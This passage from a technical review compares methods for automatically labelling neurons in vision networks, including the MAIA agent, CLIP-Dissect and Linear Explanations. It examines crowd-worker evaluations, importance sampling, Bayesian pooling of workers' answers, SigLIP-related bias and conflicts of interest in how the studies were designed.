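Rott Shaham and colleagues ran another test, with crowd workers, on the neurons that the experts had labelled. A worker read one description of a neuron and saw four sets of four photographs from ImageNet's validation images. Three sets were random, and the worker had to pick the one that activated the neuron strongly, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Ten workers did each task, for 25 neurons per network.

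| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

The published margins of error are four to six points, about what one would expect from 250 independent answers. Experts scored highest on every network. Their small lead on CLIP's network could be due to chance, but their 14-point lead on DINO is too large for that, at least for these 25 neurons.

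Averaged over the three networks, workers in this test picked the right photographs 57 per cent of the time with MILAN's labels, 70 per cent with MAIA's and 79 per cent with the experts', which puts MAIA a bit closer to the experts than to MILAN. The study's abstract calls MAIA's descriptions comparable to those of human experts, which is a fair summary of the forced choice on artificial neurons but too generous for this test.

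This is probably the study's best evidence about real neurons, because workers had to use a label to pick out photographs instead of saying whether they liked it. But a label that is too broad can still succeed. If a neuron responds only to Ibizan hounds, the label "dogs" will usually be enough to tell its photographs from three random sets. Rott Shaham and colleagues contrasted strongly activating images with random ones because the labels describe only what activates a neuron strongly, so workers couldn't use them to rank photographs across the whole range.

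### Was it a fair contest?

MILAN was a fairly weak baseline by 2024. CLIP-Dissect picks a single word without running any experiments, yet it scored almost as high as MAIA in the automatic test on both ResNets. Its unrelated pictures also activated the neurons less than MAIA's did. CLIP-Dissect narrowly beat MAIA on the difference between matching and unrelated pictures for ResNet-152 (2.23 to 2.17) and CLIP's network (1.81 to 1.66), even though the pool of prompts apparently came only from the labels of MAIA, MILAN and the experts. On DINO it did much worse than MAIA. The crowd workers in this study never saw CLIP-Dissect's labels, but a later study by Oikarinen and colleagues used human raters to compare it with MAIA.

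MAIA also differs from MILAN in that it runs experiments and uses GPT-4V, a far more capable model than MILAN's captioner. To separate these effects, Rott Shaham and colleagues used the expert-labelled neurons to test a version of MAIA that had only the top-activating photographs and couldn't generate pictures. It scored 3.53 on ResNet-152, compared with 3.56 for a version that used Stable Diffusion. The scores were 1.48 and 1.98 on DINO, and 2.34 and 3.62 on CLIP's network. So generated pictures made a large difference on two networks and almost none on ResNet-152, where GPT-4V's interpretation of the photographs may explain most of MAIA's lead over MILAN.

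A practical task gives stronger evidence for the value of MAIA's experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of four dog breeds, each shown mostly against one kind of background, and tested it on pictures with the pairings changed. MAIA examined 50 informative neurons and selected 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A simple classifier built on these 22 was 83.7 per cent accurate, compared with 78.6 per cent for neurons selected using MILAN's labels. When GPT-4V described the photographs instead of MILAN, accuracy fell to 69.0 per cent, so a better model was clearly not enough here. The comparison wasn't quite equal, though, because MAIA was instructed to test for robustness, while the researchers simply picked the neurons that MILAN had described in terms of dogs.

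The experts had the same tools as MAIA, so that comparison is better controlled than the one with MILAN. But they also had to work with the same unreliable image programs. A researcher who could choose other methods, or discuss a difficult neuron with a colleague, might do better than an expert working alone with a fixed set of functions.

Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised MAIA's scores on two of the networks, to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and 4.34 on CLIP's network, both above the experts' scores. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. That may be true, but DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so this version of MAIA had developed its labels using images from the same generator. The experts don't seem to have had that advantage.

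Expert labels are an imperfect standard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent on circuit analysis, the study of how parts of a model work together on a task. The agent looked competitive with published expert explanations on six tasks, but a closer look showed that the expert explanations could be subjective or incomplete. The MAIA study used only one expert per neuron, so its expert labels can't be checked against each other for these problems, and two experts might have disagreed with each other as much as either did with MAIA.

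### Successor agents

Nobody appears to have repeated the expert comparison or compared a newer agent with people's labels for vision neurons. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces the closest successor, SAIA. Three of MAIA's developers also worked on SAIA, which investigates whole models instead of neurons. It looks for features that a model wrongly depends on, such as a classroom background when the model is supposed to recognise a teacher.

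SAIA addresses MAIA's tendency to stop too early. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right, and for pictures that should score low. If the scores from the model under study don't separate the two groups well enough, SAIA starts another round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. A conclusion based on a single underwater picture would probably fail this check, because other underwater pictures would have to score high too.

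Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models they had built with a known dependence, much as Rott Shaham and colleagues built their artificial neurons. SAIA's results improved with more rounds of self-checking, and it beat versions without it. This suggests that self-checking could also improve MAIA's neuron labels, but the experiment didn't test that.

Zaigrajew and colleagues mention another successor, OpenMAIA, and criticise both agents as complex and hard to interpret. They argue that a small language model and an image generator in a simple loop are enough to label neurons. Their benchmark includes neither agent, so it can't show whether the extra complexity is worth it.

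## Marking concepts across the whole activation range: five labellers compared in 2025 and 2026

Describe-and-Dissect won the vote on ten images by more than two to one, but it did no better than CLIP-Dissect when workers judged images from the whole activation range. Oikarinen and colleagues ran that comparison twice, with five labellers and two networks. They presented the first round at a workshop in 2025 and published a larger second round in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*. Linear Explanations, a labeller absent from the human comparisons described so far, scored highest in both rounds. MILAN and Network Dissection were eliminated before any worker saw their labels.

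### One concept and fifteen images

Each screen showed 15 images under a request such as "Select all the images that contain: ground beetle." Workers clicked the images that fit, and the instructions advised them to look up any term they didn't know. They saw one label at a time rather than choosing between labels, so polished wording gave a label no advantage as long as workers understood it.

Workers spent about 15 seconds on each screen and earned five cents for it. They had to meet the same requirements that Bai and colleagues set for the vote on ten images, so a difference in worker quality probably doesn't explain the different result.

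Oikarinen and colleagues scored each label by the Pearson correlation between activation and concept. With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ for the activation and the concept's presence on image $i$, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula shortens to

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\, \bar c_i$$

In this form the score is simply an average of one product per image, so researchers can estimate it from a sample of images.

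They chose correlation because it had passed two checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. One check takes the correct record of which images contain a concept and deletes half of the entries at random, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The other adds false entries, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Of the 18 measures in that paper, only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and two scores that balance precision against recall.

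Another reason to look beyond the top images is unrelated to scoring. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 100 images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5 per cent of its total effect, and the top tenth of all images accounted for 31 per cent. One neuron in Layer 4 responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more moderately to dog-like animals, so a worker shown only its ten most activating images would miss the animals.

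### Which images to show

Labelling all 50,000 validation images for one label, with three workers per image, would cost about $600. The 1,000 labels in this study would have cost $600,000, so Oikarinen and colleagues needed a sample.

The obvious choice is a random sample in which every image has the same chance of appearing, but it fails for rare concepts, and most concepts are rare. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each class. If 180 images come from the full 50,000 at random, the chance that none of them belongs to a given class is

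$$0.999^{180} \approx 0.84$$

Five times out of six, the workers would have nothing to click, so the sample would not show how the neuron responds to the concept and the correlation would be impossible to estimate.

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing useful images more often and correcting for it afterwards. The most useful images are those that contribute most to the average, so the ideal chance of drawing an image is proportional to $|\bar a_i \bar c_i|$. The activation is known in advance. The presence of the concept is not, since finding it out is the workers' job, so SigLIP supplies a guess. SigLIP, the CLIP-like network that also appeared in the automatic scores for LINE, estimates the probability that an image contains a given concept. The final sampling rule is

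$$q(x_i) = 0.8\, q^{\mathrm{SigLIP}}(x_i) + 0.2\, p(x_i)$$

where $q^{\mathrm{SigLIP}}$ is the ideal rule with SigLIP's guesses filled in, and $p$ gives every image the same chance. One draw in five therefore ignores SigLIP.

A sample chosen this way has far too many lizards in it, so the researchers multiply each image's product by a weight, $w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i)$, before they take the average over the $n$ images in the sample:

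$$\hat\rho = \frac{w_1 \bar a_1 \bar c_1 + w_2 \bar a_2 \bar c_2 + \dots + w_n \bar a_n \bar c_n}{n}$$

If the rule makes a lizard photograph 100 times more likely to appear than a uniform draw would, that photograph gets a weight of 1/100. The uniform part of the rule keeps $q$ at or above a fifth of $p$, so no image can have a weight above 5.

Because of the correction, a bad guess by SigLIP doesn't bias the score, but it does make it noisier. In a simulation with correct answers and 180 images per neuron, the estimated correlation was off by an average of 9 per cent of its true value for neurons whose concept SigLIP detected almost perfectly, compared with 68 per cent under uniform sampling. For neurons whose concept SigLIP detected little better than chance, both methods were off by 27 per cent. "Patterned items" is presumably harder for SigLIP to detect than "lizard", so scores may be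 less precise for labellers that write loose phrases than for those that pick nouns.

### Pooling three unreliable answers

Oikarinen and colleagues measured how often workers make mistakes in a trial with ten ResNet-50 neurons. The labels named ImageNet classes or broader categories, such as kinds of animal, so the correct answers were known. Nine workers judged each of 600 images per neuron, and 23 per cent of their answers were wrong.

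A majority vote among three workers doesn't solve the problem. If each of them errs independently at that rate, at least two of the three will be wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.23^2 \times 0.77 + 0.23^3 \approx 0.13$$

If a concept appears in one of a thousand images, the workers' majority vote on each image would produce about 134 false positives and at most one true positive, so the correlation would mostly reflect their mistakes.

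*Beyond Top Activations* instead combines the answers using Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability that the image contains the concept, then multiplies the odds by $0.77/0.23 \approx 3.35$ for each "yes" and divides them by the same number for each "no". It uses the final probability, rather than a yes or no, as the value for the concept's presence when calculating the correlation.

Oikarinen and colleagues report results with two kinds of prior. The uniform prior is 5 per cent for every image and every concept, so only the workers' answers distinguish one image from another. The SigLIP prior is the probability SigLIP gives that the concept is present in the image. The table shows how three workers' answers change three possible priors.

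| Workers who say yes | Uniform prior of 5% | SigLIP prior of 90% | SigLIP prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 66% | 99.7% | 3.6% |
| 2 of 3 | 15% | 97% | 0.3% |
| 1 of 3 | 1.5% | 73% | 0.03% |
| 0 of 3 | 0.1% | 19% | 0.003% |

With the uniform prior, the concept is still unlikely after two votes out of three, which is reasonable when most images don't contain it and workers err so often. SigLIP's estimate, when used as the prior, can outweigh the workers' votes. In the first round, Oikarinen and colleagues kept that estimate between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent so that it couldn't dominate completely. If they used the same limits in the second round, it could still outweigh a unanimous vote. If all three workers clicked on an image, the probability could rise from 0.1 to only 3.6 per cent, and if none of them clicked, it could fall from 99.9 to only 96 per cent.

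The calculation also depends on workers erring independently and equally often on every image, which is unrealistic because some images and concepts are harder than others. Oikarinen and colleagues tried letting the error rate vary between images. This version did slightly worse than the simple one on the trial data, perhaps because even nine answers are too few to estimate an image's error rate.

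In *Beyond Top Activations*, importance sampling cuts the number of images needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 13, and the pooling cuts the number of answers needed per image by a factor of about 3. Together they cut the cost by a factor of about 40, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The 2025 version gave a factor of about 150, based on a smaller trial with five neurons and a 13 per cent error rate.

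### The automatic screen

Oikarinen and colleagues could not afford to test every labeller with people, so they first used an automatic test to choose five. This test computes the same correlation but uses SigLIP in place of the workers. Oikarinen and Weng had proposed it in 2024, following a similar procedure for language models.

INVERT, a labeller from the CoSy benchmark, picks the class, or combination of classes, with the highest AUC. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. It needs only a class name for every image, not outlines of objects.

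Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, one description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The method fits the weights to the neuron's activations on both strongly and weakly activating images. It uses either a dataset's labels or SigLIP's estimates to determine which images contain each concept.

A label that sums or combines concepts needs a separate set of answers for each one, so the crowd study limited these two labellers to a single concept per label. The table gives the screen's scores under the same limit.

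| Labeller | ResNet-50, Layer 4 | ViT-B/16, Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, with SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear Explanations, with dataset labels | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

Only one version of Linear Explanations went forward, which left room for both MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect. FALCON was not in the screen.

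On ResNet-50, Network Dissection scored only 0.016 less than MAIA, whose score had a standard error of 0.009 because it came from only 100 neurons. Network Dissection and MILAN both scored very low on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, but they were built for neurons that have an activation map. Each ViT-B/16 neuron had only a single activation value, so Oikarinen and colleagues filled a map with copies of it. They concede that this may partly explain the low scores.

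They also think that Network Dissection might have done better in earlier layers, or on networks trained to recognise places, because Broden has few names for the animal species that matter in the last layers of an ImageNet classifier. The absence of Network Dissection and MILAN from the crowd study therefore reflects how SigLIP scored their labels on two late layers, since no worker in either round compared those labels with any others.

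The screen's organisers had an interest in its outcome. Oikarinen and Weng developed Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect, which took the top two places in the crowd study. But they and their teammate Akshay Kulkarni also helped develop Describe-and-Dissect, which did poorly.

### Scores in the final round

The final round covered 100 random neurons in each network. For every label, three workers judged each of 180 images, for 540 answers per label and 540,000 in total. The table gives the average correlations.

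| Labeller | ResNet-50, uniform prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B/16, uniform prior | ViT-B/16, SigLIP prior | Both networks, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.1261 | 0.1803 | 0.1018 | 0.2450 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.1017 | 0.1356 | 0.0934 | 0.1568 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | 0.0977 | 0.1472 | 0.0637 | 0.1167 | 0.132 |
| MAIA | 0.0876 | 0.0992 | 0.0555 | 0.1257 | 0.113 |
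| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.1011 | 0.1179 | 0.0689 | 0.0904 | 0.104 |

The standard errors are between 0.005 and 0.011 on ResNet-50 and between 0.012 and 0.021 on ViT-B/16.

On ResNet-50 with the uniform prior, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect are effectively tied, with scores 0.0006 apart. With a plain majority vote, both score 0.0978. On ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect leads by 0.0245, but this is only about 1.3 times the combined standard error.

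With the SigLIP prior, CLIP-Dissect's lead over Describe-and-Dissect grows to 0.018 on ResNet-50, less than twice the standard error, and to 0.066 on ViT-B/16, nearly three times the standard error. So Describe-and-Dissect's large lead on the top ten images disappears over the whole activation range, whichever prior is used. It is much less certain that CLIP-Dissect is better over that range, because its only clear lead is on one network with the SigLIP prior.

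All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.213 means the concept's presence accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in activation. Scores are unavoidably lowered to some extent because a yes-or-no concept cannot follow an activation that varies by degree, and because workers' mistakes push every score towards zero. The neurons themselves seem to be the larger cause. Many in ResNet-50 respond to several unrelated things, such as trains and invertebrates in one case, which no single concept can cover. ViT-B/16 has some neurons with very clear concepts, including one that appears to activate only on mountain goats, and the best labels for a few of these scored above 0.5.

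The quality of each labeller's labels also varies a good deal around its average. MAIA's label for one ResNet-50 neuron, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", was the best of the five. For other neurons its labels were too specific or missed the concept, and sometimes it returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which is a legitimate result but gives a worker nothing to look for. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that labellers built on language models score lower mainly because they are inconsistent in this way and focus on top-activating images.

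### The smaller round in 2025

The first round used the same two layers but only 90 images per label and two workers per image, and it cost $720. With the SigLIP prior, the five labellers ranked in the same order as in the final round, with average scores ranging from 0.224 for Linear Explanations to 0.128 for Describe-and-Dissect.

With the uniform prior on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.1576 and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.1500 in the 2025 paper. Each score had a standard error of 0.013, so the difference was well within chance. The two methods tied in the final round, which had three times as many answers.

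The scores in that column of the table fell by between a fifth and just over a third from one round to the next, with CLIP-Dissect going from 0.1500 to 0.1017. The labels are very unlikely to have become that much worse. Between the rounds, Oikarinen and colleagues raised the assumed error rate from 13 to 23 per cent and the uniform prior from 1 to 5 per cent, and they changed the sampling rule. The size of a score evidently depends on choices like these, so scores from the two rounds are not directly comparable.

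### How far the workers agreed

Fleiss's kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the final round it was low, at 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B/16.

Three of the researchers also rated images for the ten neurons in the trial and reached a kappa of 0.774, compared with 0.395 for paid workers on the same neurons. That gap is the better measure of what more careful raters would add. The main study's kappas of 0.274 and 0.191 are not directly comparable with 0.774, because the trial used class names chosen to be fairly clear, whereas the main study used whatever the labellers had produced. The further drop from 0.395 in the main study probably comes from vaguer labels and harder concepts.

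The trial figure also casts some doubt on the pooling formula. If every worker made independent mistakes on 23 per cent of images, kappa could not exceed about 0.29, even with the concept present in half of the images. The observed 0.395 is higher, so workers must tend to get the same images wrong. Three matching answers are therefore weaker evidence than the formula implies. This should affect all five labellers to some extent, but most where a label makes a particular mistake likely, for instance by naming a beetle that most people can't tell from other beetles.

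Oikarinen and colleagues also worry that, because crowd workers are not experts, a study like this one may favour simple labels over accurate ones that take specialist knowledge to apply. They suggest recruiting experts for comparisons of that kind.

### SigLIP's part in the winner's lead

Linear Explanations came first in every column of the results, but its lead over the runner-up depends heavily on the prior. With people's answers alone, it led CLIP-Dissect by 0.024 on ResNet-50 and by 0.008 on ViT-B/16. Oikarinen and colleagues report p-values of 0.06 and 0.43, so neither lead is statistically significant. A two-sided test using the published averages and standard errors gives p-values of about 0.09 and 0.65, which are not significant either. Adding the SigLIP prior, with no extra human answers, raised the leads to 0.045 on ResNet-50 and 0.088 on ViT-B/16, and both were significant.

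The test they used treats the two sets of scores as coming from unrelated neurons, although both labellers described the same 100. A paired test would compare the labels neuron by neuron and might well give a more conclusive result on ResNet-50. Linear Explanations had a significant lead over the other three labellers with either prior.

The lead may have grown because SigLIP removes some of the workers' mistakes. These mistakes weaken every correlation, especially for rare concepts, where false positives easily outnumber true ones. If Linear Explanations tends to choose rarer and more exact concepts than CLIP-Dissect, its labels would benefit most from cleaner data, and the larger lead would be the more accurate one.

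Another possible explanation is bias, because SigLIP was used both to produce the labels and to judge them. Linear Explanations picks its concept from SigLIP's estimates of what is in each image. If SigLIP mistakes some wolves for huskies, the method may label a neuron "husky", and a prior from SigLIP will then support the same mistake. Oikarinen and Weng warned in 2024 that the network used to score an explanation should differ from the one that produced it, because a misunderstanding shared by both would otherwise earn a high score. They therefore scored Linear Explanations with a larger version of SigLIP than the one it had learned from.

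The crowd study seems to have been less strict. In the 2024 paper, Linear Explanations learned from the ViT-L-16-384 version. Oikarinen and colleagues say they used the same version to choose images and obtain the prior, though another passage on their methods mentions the larger one. The labels probably came from the unchanged 2024 procedure, since the scores for its longer explanations match to four decimal places in the two papers.

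The order of the labellers on ViT-B/16 is the best sign that SigLIP shaped the result. With the uniform prior, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were followed by Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT and MAIA, in that order. With the SigLIP prior, the order of the last three was reversed, which matched the automatic screen, where no people took part. Oikarinen and colleagues took the similar order of the labellers in the screen and the crowd study as evidence that automatic scoring is reliable, but this evidence is weaker when SigLIP contributes to both. On ResNet-50, too, the two labellers that write free text gained least from SigLIP, with gains of 0.017 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.012 for MAIA, compared with 0.034 to 0.054 for the three that choose from a list.

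Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether the choice of network mattered by recalculating the final scores with SigLIP 2, a larger and more recent model, as the prior. The averages were 0.219 for Linear Explanations, 0.155 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.137 for INVERT, 0.120 for MAIA and 0.114 for Describe-and-Dissect. The order didn't change, and Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.064 instead of 0.067.

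This makes it unlikely that the result depends on a quirk of one model. It can't rule out a bias that both models share, and SigLIP 2 is SigLIP's direct successor. If both confuse the same two dog breeds, or both recognise a plain noun more readily than a phrase like "colorful nature scenes", swapping one for the other won't remove the advantage. A prior from an unrelated network would have been a stricter test. Oikarinen and colleagues tried the original CLIP as the prior in their ten-neuron trial, where it beat SigLIP once there were enough human answers, but they report no final scores with it.

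The earlier paper offers some evidence against a large bias. Oikarinen and Weng repeated their automatic test with a scoring network from another family, and the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations still outperformed the version trained on dataset labels.

Leaving SigLIP out of the pooling also has a drawback, because scores based only on human answers are not very accurate. At the chosen number of images and workers, the trial suggested an average error of about 25 per cent of the true correlation when using the uniform prior, and about 20 per cent when using the SigLIP prior. In the same trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per label with the uniform prior. The final round collected 540 answers per label, so by that estimate its human-only scores are slightly less accurate than SigLIP's.

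But the trial's conditions favoured SigLIP. The test labels were ImageNet classes and categories, and Oikarinen and Weng had already used ImageNet's validation labels to adjust SigLIP's probabilities. Nobody has measured its accuracy on labels like "patterned items" or "dogs and their activities", so the advice to trust SigLIP over a few hundred human answers has no direct support for such labels.

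### A score that suits the winner

Linear Explanations also had an advantage unrelated to SigLIP. The study ranked labels by their correlation with the neuron's activation. Linear Explanations fits that activation as closely as possible, and when it can use only one concept, this is nearly the same as choosing the concept with the highest correlation. FALCON had a similar advantage in its own vote.

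The match is easier to defend here, because a neuron's label should arguably predict its activation on any image. Still, the other four labellers were designed for something else, and a user who only wants to know what activates a neuron most may not care that they fell short here.

INVERT's AUC covers the whole range of activation, since it compares all the images with a concept to all those without it. Oikarinen and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call Linear Explanations the only one of the five that tries to explain that range. Bykov and colleagues found that the highest AUC usually goes to a single narrow class. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 and covered 0.3 per cent of the images. A broader description in terms of public transport and motor vehicles covered 1.6 per cent but had an AUC of only 0.82.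 AUC doesn't lower the narrow label's score for the other vehicles that activate the neuron, as long as the label's own few images rank near the top. INVERT has a setting that forces it to choose broader classes, so its result here may not be its best.

The crowd study also departs from its developers' own advice, in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, to score labels on different images from those that produced them. It used the ImageNet validation set for both, except with labellers that need a special dataset. Linear Explanations fits its weights on 70 per cent of its images, so most of the images that the workers judged were probably also used to choose its labels. The effect is likely to be small, because a method that picks one concept to fit tens of thousands of images can hardly overfit to them.

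### Substitute models and running costs

The comparison used modified versions of two of the five labellers. Describe-and-Dissect ran with Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, because calling OpenAI's model for thousands of neurons would have been expensive. The change probably didn't harm the labels, since Bai and colleagues had already found that the older Llama 2 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in this role. Scores for the original version on the same neurons would show whether it did, but Oikarinen and colleagues don't report them.

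MAIA used GPT-4o, a cheaper and more capable model, in place of GPT-4V. Labelling 100 neurons still cost $65 for ResNet-50 and $116 for ViT-B/16, including second attempts for neurons whose first run had failed. Three open models that can read images failed as substitutes because they wrote code that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts or accepted only one image at a time.

On a single graphics processor, labelling all 2,048 neurons in Layer 4 of ResNet-50 takes about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect, an hour with INVERT or Linear Explanations, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA. At $65 per hundred neurons, MAIA would cost about $1,300 for the layer. The extra time and money produced no measurable gain in correlation, at least on these two layers. However, agents and language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so MAIA's score reflects a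 2024 model more than the approach.

Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that language-model labellers might do better on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's activity into parts that each tend to respond to one thing. The images that activate a feature most strongly would then be fairly representative of the other images that activate it.

### Finding neurons for new classes

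*Beyond Top Activations* also repeats a task from Bai and colleagues, who used labels to find neurons in Layer 4 of ResNet-50 for the classes of other image collections. This test uses neither workers nor the SigLIP prior. The table gives the average AUC of the chosen neurons.

| Labeller | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
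| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

The overall order is the same as in the crowd study, although INVERT ranks above CLIP-Dissect on CIFAR-100 and below Describe-and-Dissect on Places365. MAIA is missing, presumably because it had labelled only 100 of the layer's neurons.

The score depends on real class labels, so this result is the most independent support for Linear Explanations, and it suggests that the method's lead is not an artefact of SigLIP. The lead is small, however, and only 0.001 on Places365. The task may also favour labellers that answer in plain nouns, because the researchers match labels to class names by text similarity, and an extra word like "sightings" lowers that similarity.

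## How study design changed the rankings

The human studies found different labellers to be best, but they also used different tasks, images and neurons. The table lists every study that used people's judgements to compare a labeller with a rival, human-written labels or random words. It leaves out votes between two versions of the same program. The correlations in the last two rows use the SigLIP prior.

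| Study | Task | Images shown | Neurons | Raters | Entrants | Winner and margin | Did the team make the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Accept or reject one label | 15 strongest, patches highlighted | 882 | Crowd workers | Network Dissection, human phrases | Human phrases, 83% accepted to 58% | No |
| *GAN Dissection* | Accept or reject one label | 20 strongest, patches highlighted | 201 | Crowd workers | A relative of Network Dissection, human words | Human words, 201 accepted to 149 | No |
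| Oikarinen and Weng | Rate one label | 10 strongest | About 1,500 | 3 workers per label | CLIP-Dissect, random words | CLIP-Dissect, 3.57 to 2.61 | Yes |
| Kalibhat and colleagues | Choose the best of three | Crops of strong images, plus similar weak images | 115 | Crowd workers, number not given | FALCON, MILAN, Network Dissection | FALCON, 86% to MILAN's 13% | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Rate four labels, then choose the best | 10 strongest | 1,000 | 3 workers per neuron | Describe-and-Dissect, CLIP-Dissect, MILAN, Network Dissection | Describe-and-Dissect, 2.2 and 2.8 votes to one | Yes |
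| Rott Shaham and colleagues, artificial neurons | Choose the label closer to a known answer | None | 85 | 10 workers per pair | MAIA, MILAN, experts | MAIA over MILAN, 73% to 27%; level with experts | Yes |
| Rott Shaham and colleagues, real neurons | Use a label to pick the strong photographs | One strong set, three random sets | 75 | 10 workers per task | MAIA, MILAN, experts | Experts, 79% correct to MAIA's 70% | No |
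| Oikarinen and colleagues | Mark images that contain a concept | 90 from the whole range | 200 | 2 workers per image | Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA, Describe-and-Dissect | Linear Explanations, 0.224 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.184 | Yes |
| *Beyond Top Activations* | Mark images that contain a concept | 180 from the whole range | 200 | 3 workers per image | The same five | Linear Explanations, 0.213 to CLIP-Dissect's 0.146 | Yes |

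An automatic labeller ranked first in six of these nine comparisons, and each time at least one member of the study's team had helped build it. In the other three, labels written by people ranked above the team's own labeller.

FALCON, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA each won in the paper that introduced it, so the connection between evaluator and winner is closest for these four. It is a little weaker for MAIA, because some of its developers had also worked on MILAN. Linear Explanations already existed when the two whole-range studies began. Oikarinen and Weng had built both Linear Explanations and the runner-up, CLIP-Dissect, but their two teammates had worked on neither.

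No outside group has confirmed any of these wins with human judges, and the people who chose the images, the question and the rival programs usually had a stake in the result. A team can also leave out a vote that its program lost without readers knowing. The wins could still be real. Researchers mostly publish a new labeller because it improves on the old ones, so the newest program would often win a neutral contest too. Affiliation also doesn't explain why Describe-and-Dissect lost its lead over CLIP-Dissect, because Oikarinen and Weng worked on both programs and on the studies that ranked them in different orders.

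### What the strongest images can't reveal

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng argue that a label should let people predict which images activate a neuron and which don't. A label can fail at this in two ways. It may not fit images that do activate the neuron, which lowers its recall, or it may fit images that don't, which lowers its precision:

$$\text{recall} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{active}), \qquad \text{precision} = P(\text{active} \mid \text{concept})$$

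Ratings from workers who see only strongly activating images don't measure a label's precision. Two labels that fit the same ten pictures get the same score, even if one also fits half of the other 49,990 pictures in the dataset.

The paper classes the crowd studies of Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect as approximately tests of recall. They are only approximate because the workers judged a set of pictures as a whole and could use common sense. Someone who sees ten dogs may rate "animal" lower for being vague, and in a vote "dog" can beat "animal". But that worker is guessing that the neuron ignores other animals, and nothing on the screen can confirm this.

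An invented example shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. A neuron activates on 500 of 50,000 images. The label "animal" fits all 500 of those images and 19,500 others, "dog" fits 450 of them and 150 others, and "red collar" fits 50 of them and 10 others. The ten images that activate the neuron most strongly happen to show nine dogs and a cat, all in red collars.

| Label | Fits among the top ten | Recall over all 500 | Precision | Correlation |
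|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| dog | 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| red collar | 10 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.29 |

Workers who rank labels by the number of matching pictures will put "dog" last, even though it describes what the neuron does far better than the other labels.

The correlations are easy to check if every image counts as simply active or inactive. Let $n_a$ be the number of active images, $n_c$ the number that the label fits, $n_{ac}$ the number in both groups and $N$ the total. Then

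$$\rho = \frac{N n_{ac} - n_a n_c}{\sqrt{n_a (N-n_a)\, n_c (N-n_c)}} \approx \frac{n_{ac}}{\sqrt{n_a n_c}} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{precision}}$$

The approximation holds when both the activation and the concept are rare. For "dog" it gives 0.82, the same as the exact formula to two decimal places. Correlation is therefore roughly an average of recall and precision, and a test on top images measures at most one of them.

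"Animal" and "red collar" do well on the top ten images for different reasons. "Animal" would have perfect recall even if workers looked at all 500 active images, because a label doesn't lose recall for being broad. "Red collar" would have a recall of only 0.10 on all 500, and it does well on the top ten only because those images aren't typical of the full set.

If the recall argument is right, top-image tests reward labels that are too broad, yet *Beyond Top Activations* attributes the low scores of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA partly to labels that are too specific. Both can be true, since either fault can go unnoticed in ten images. Bai and colleagues' own examples of failure, such as "patterned items", look too broad. Nobody has counted how many of Describe-and-Dissect's labels are too broad and how many are too specific, though workers' marks on individual images would allow an estimate.

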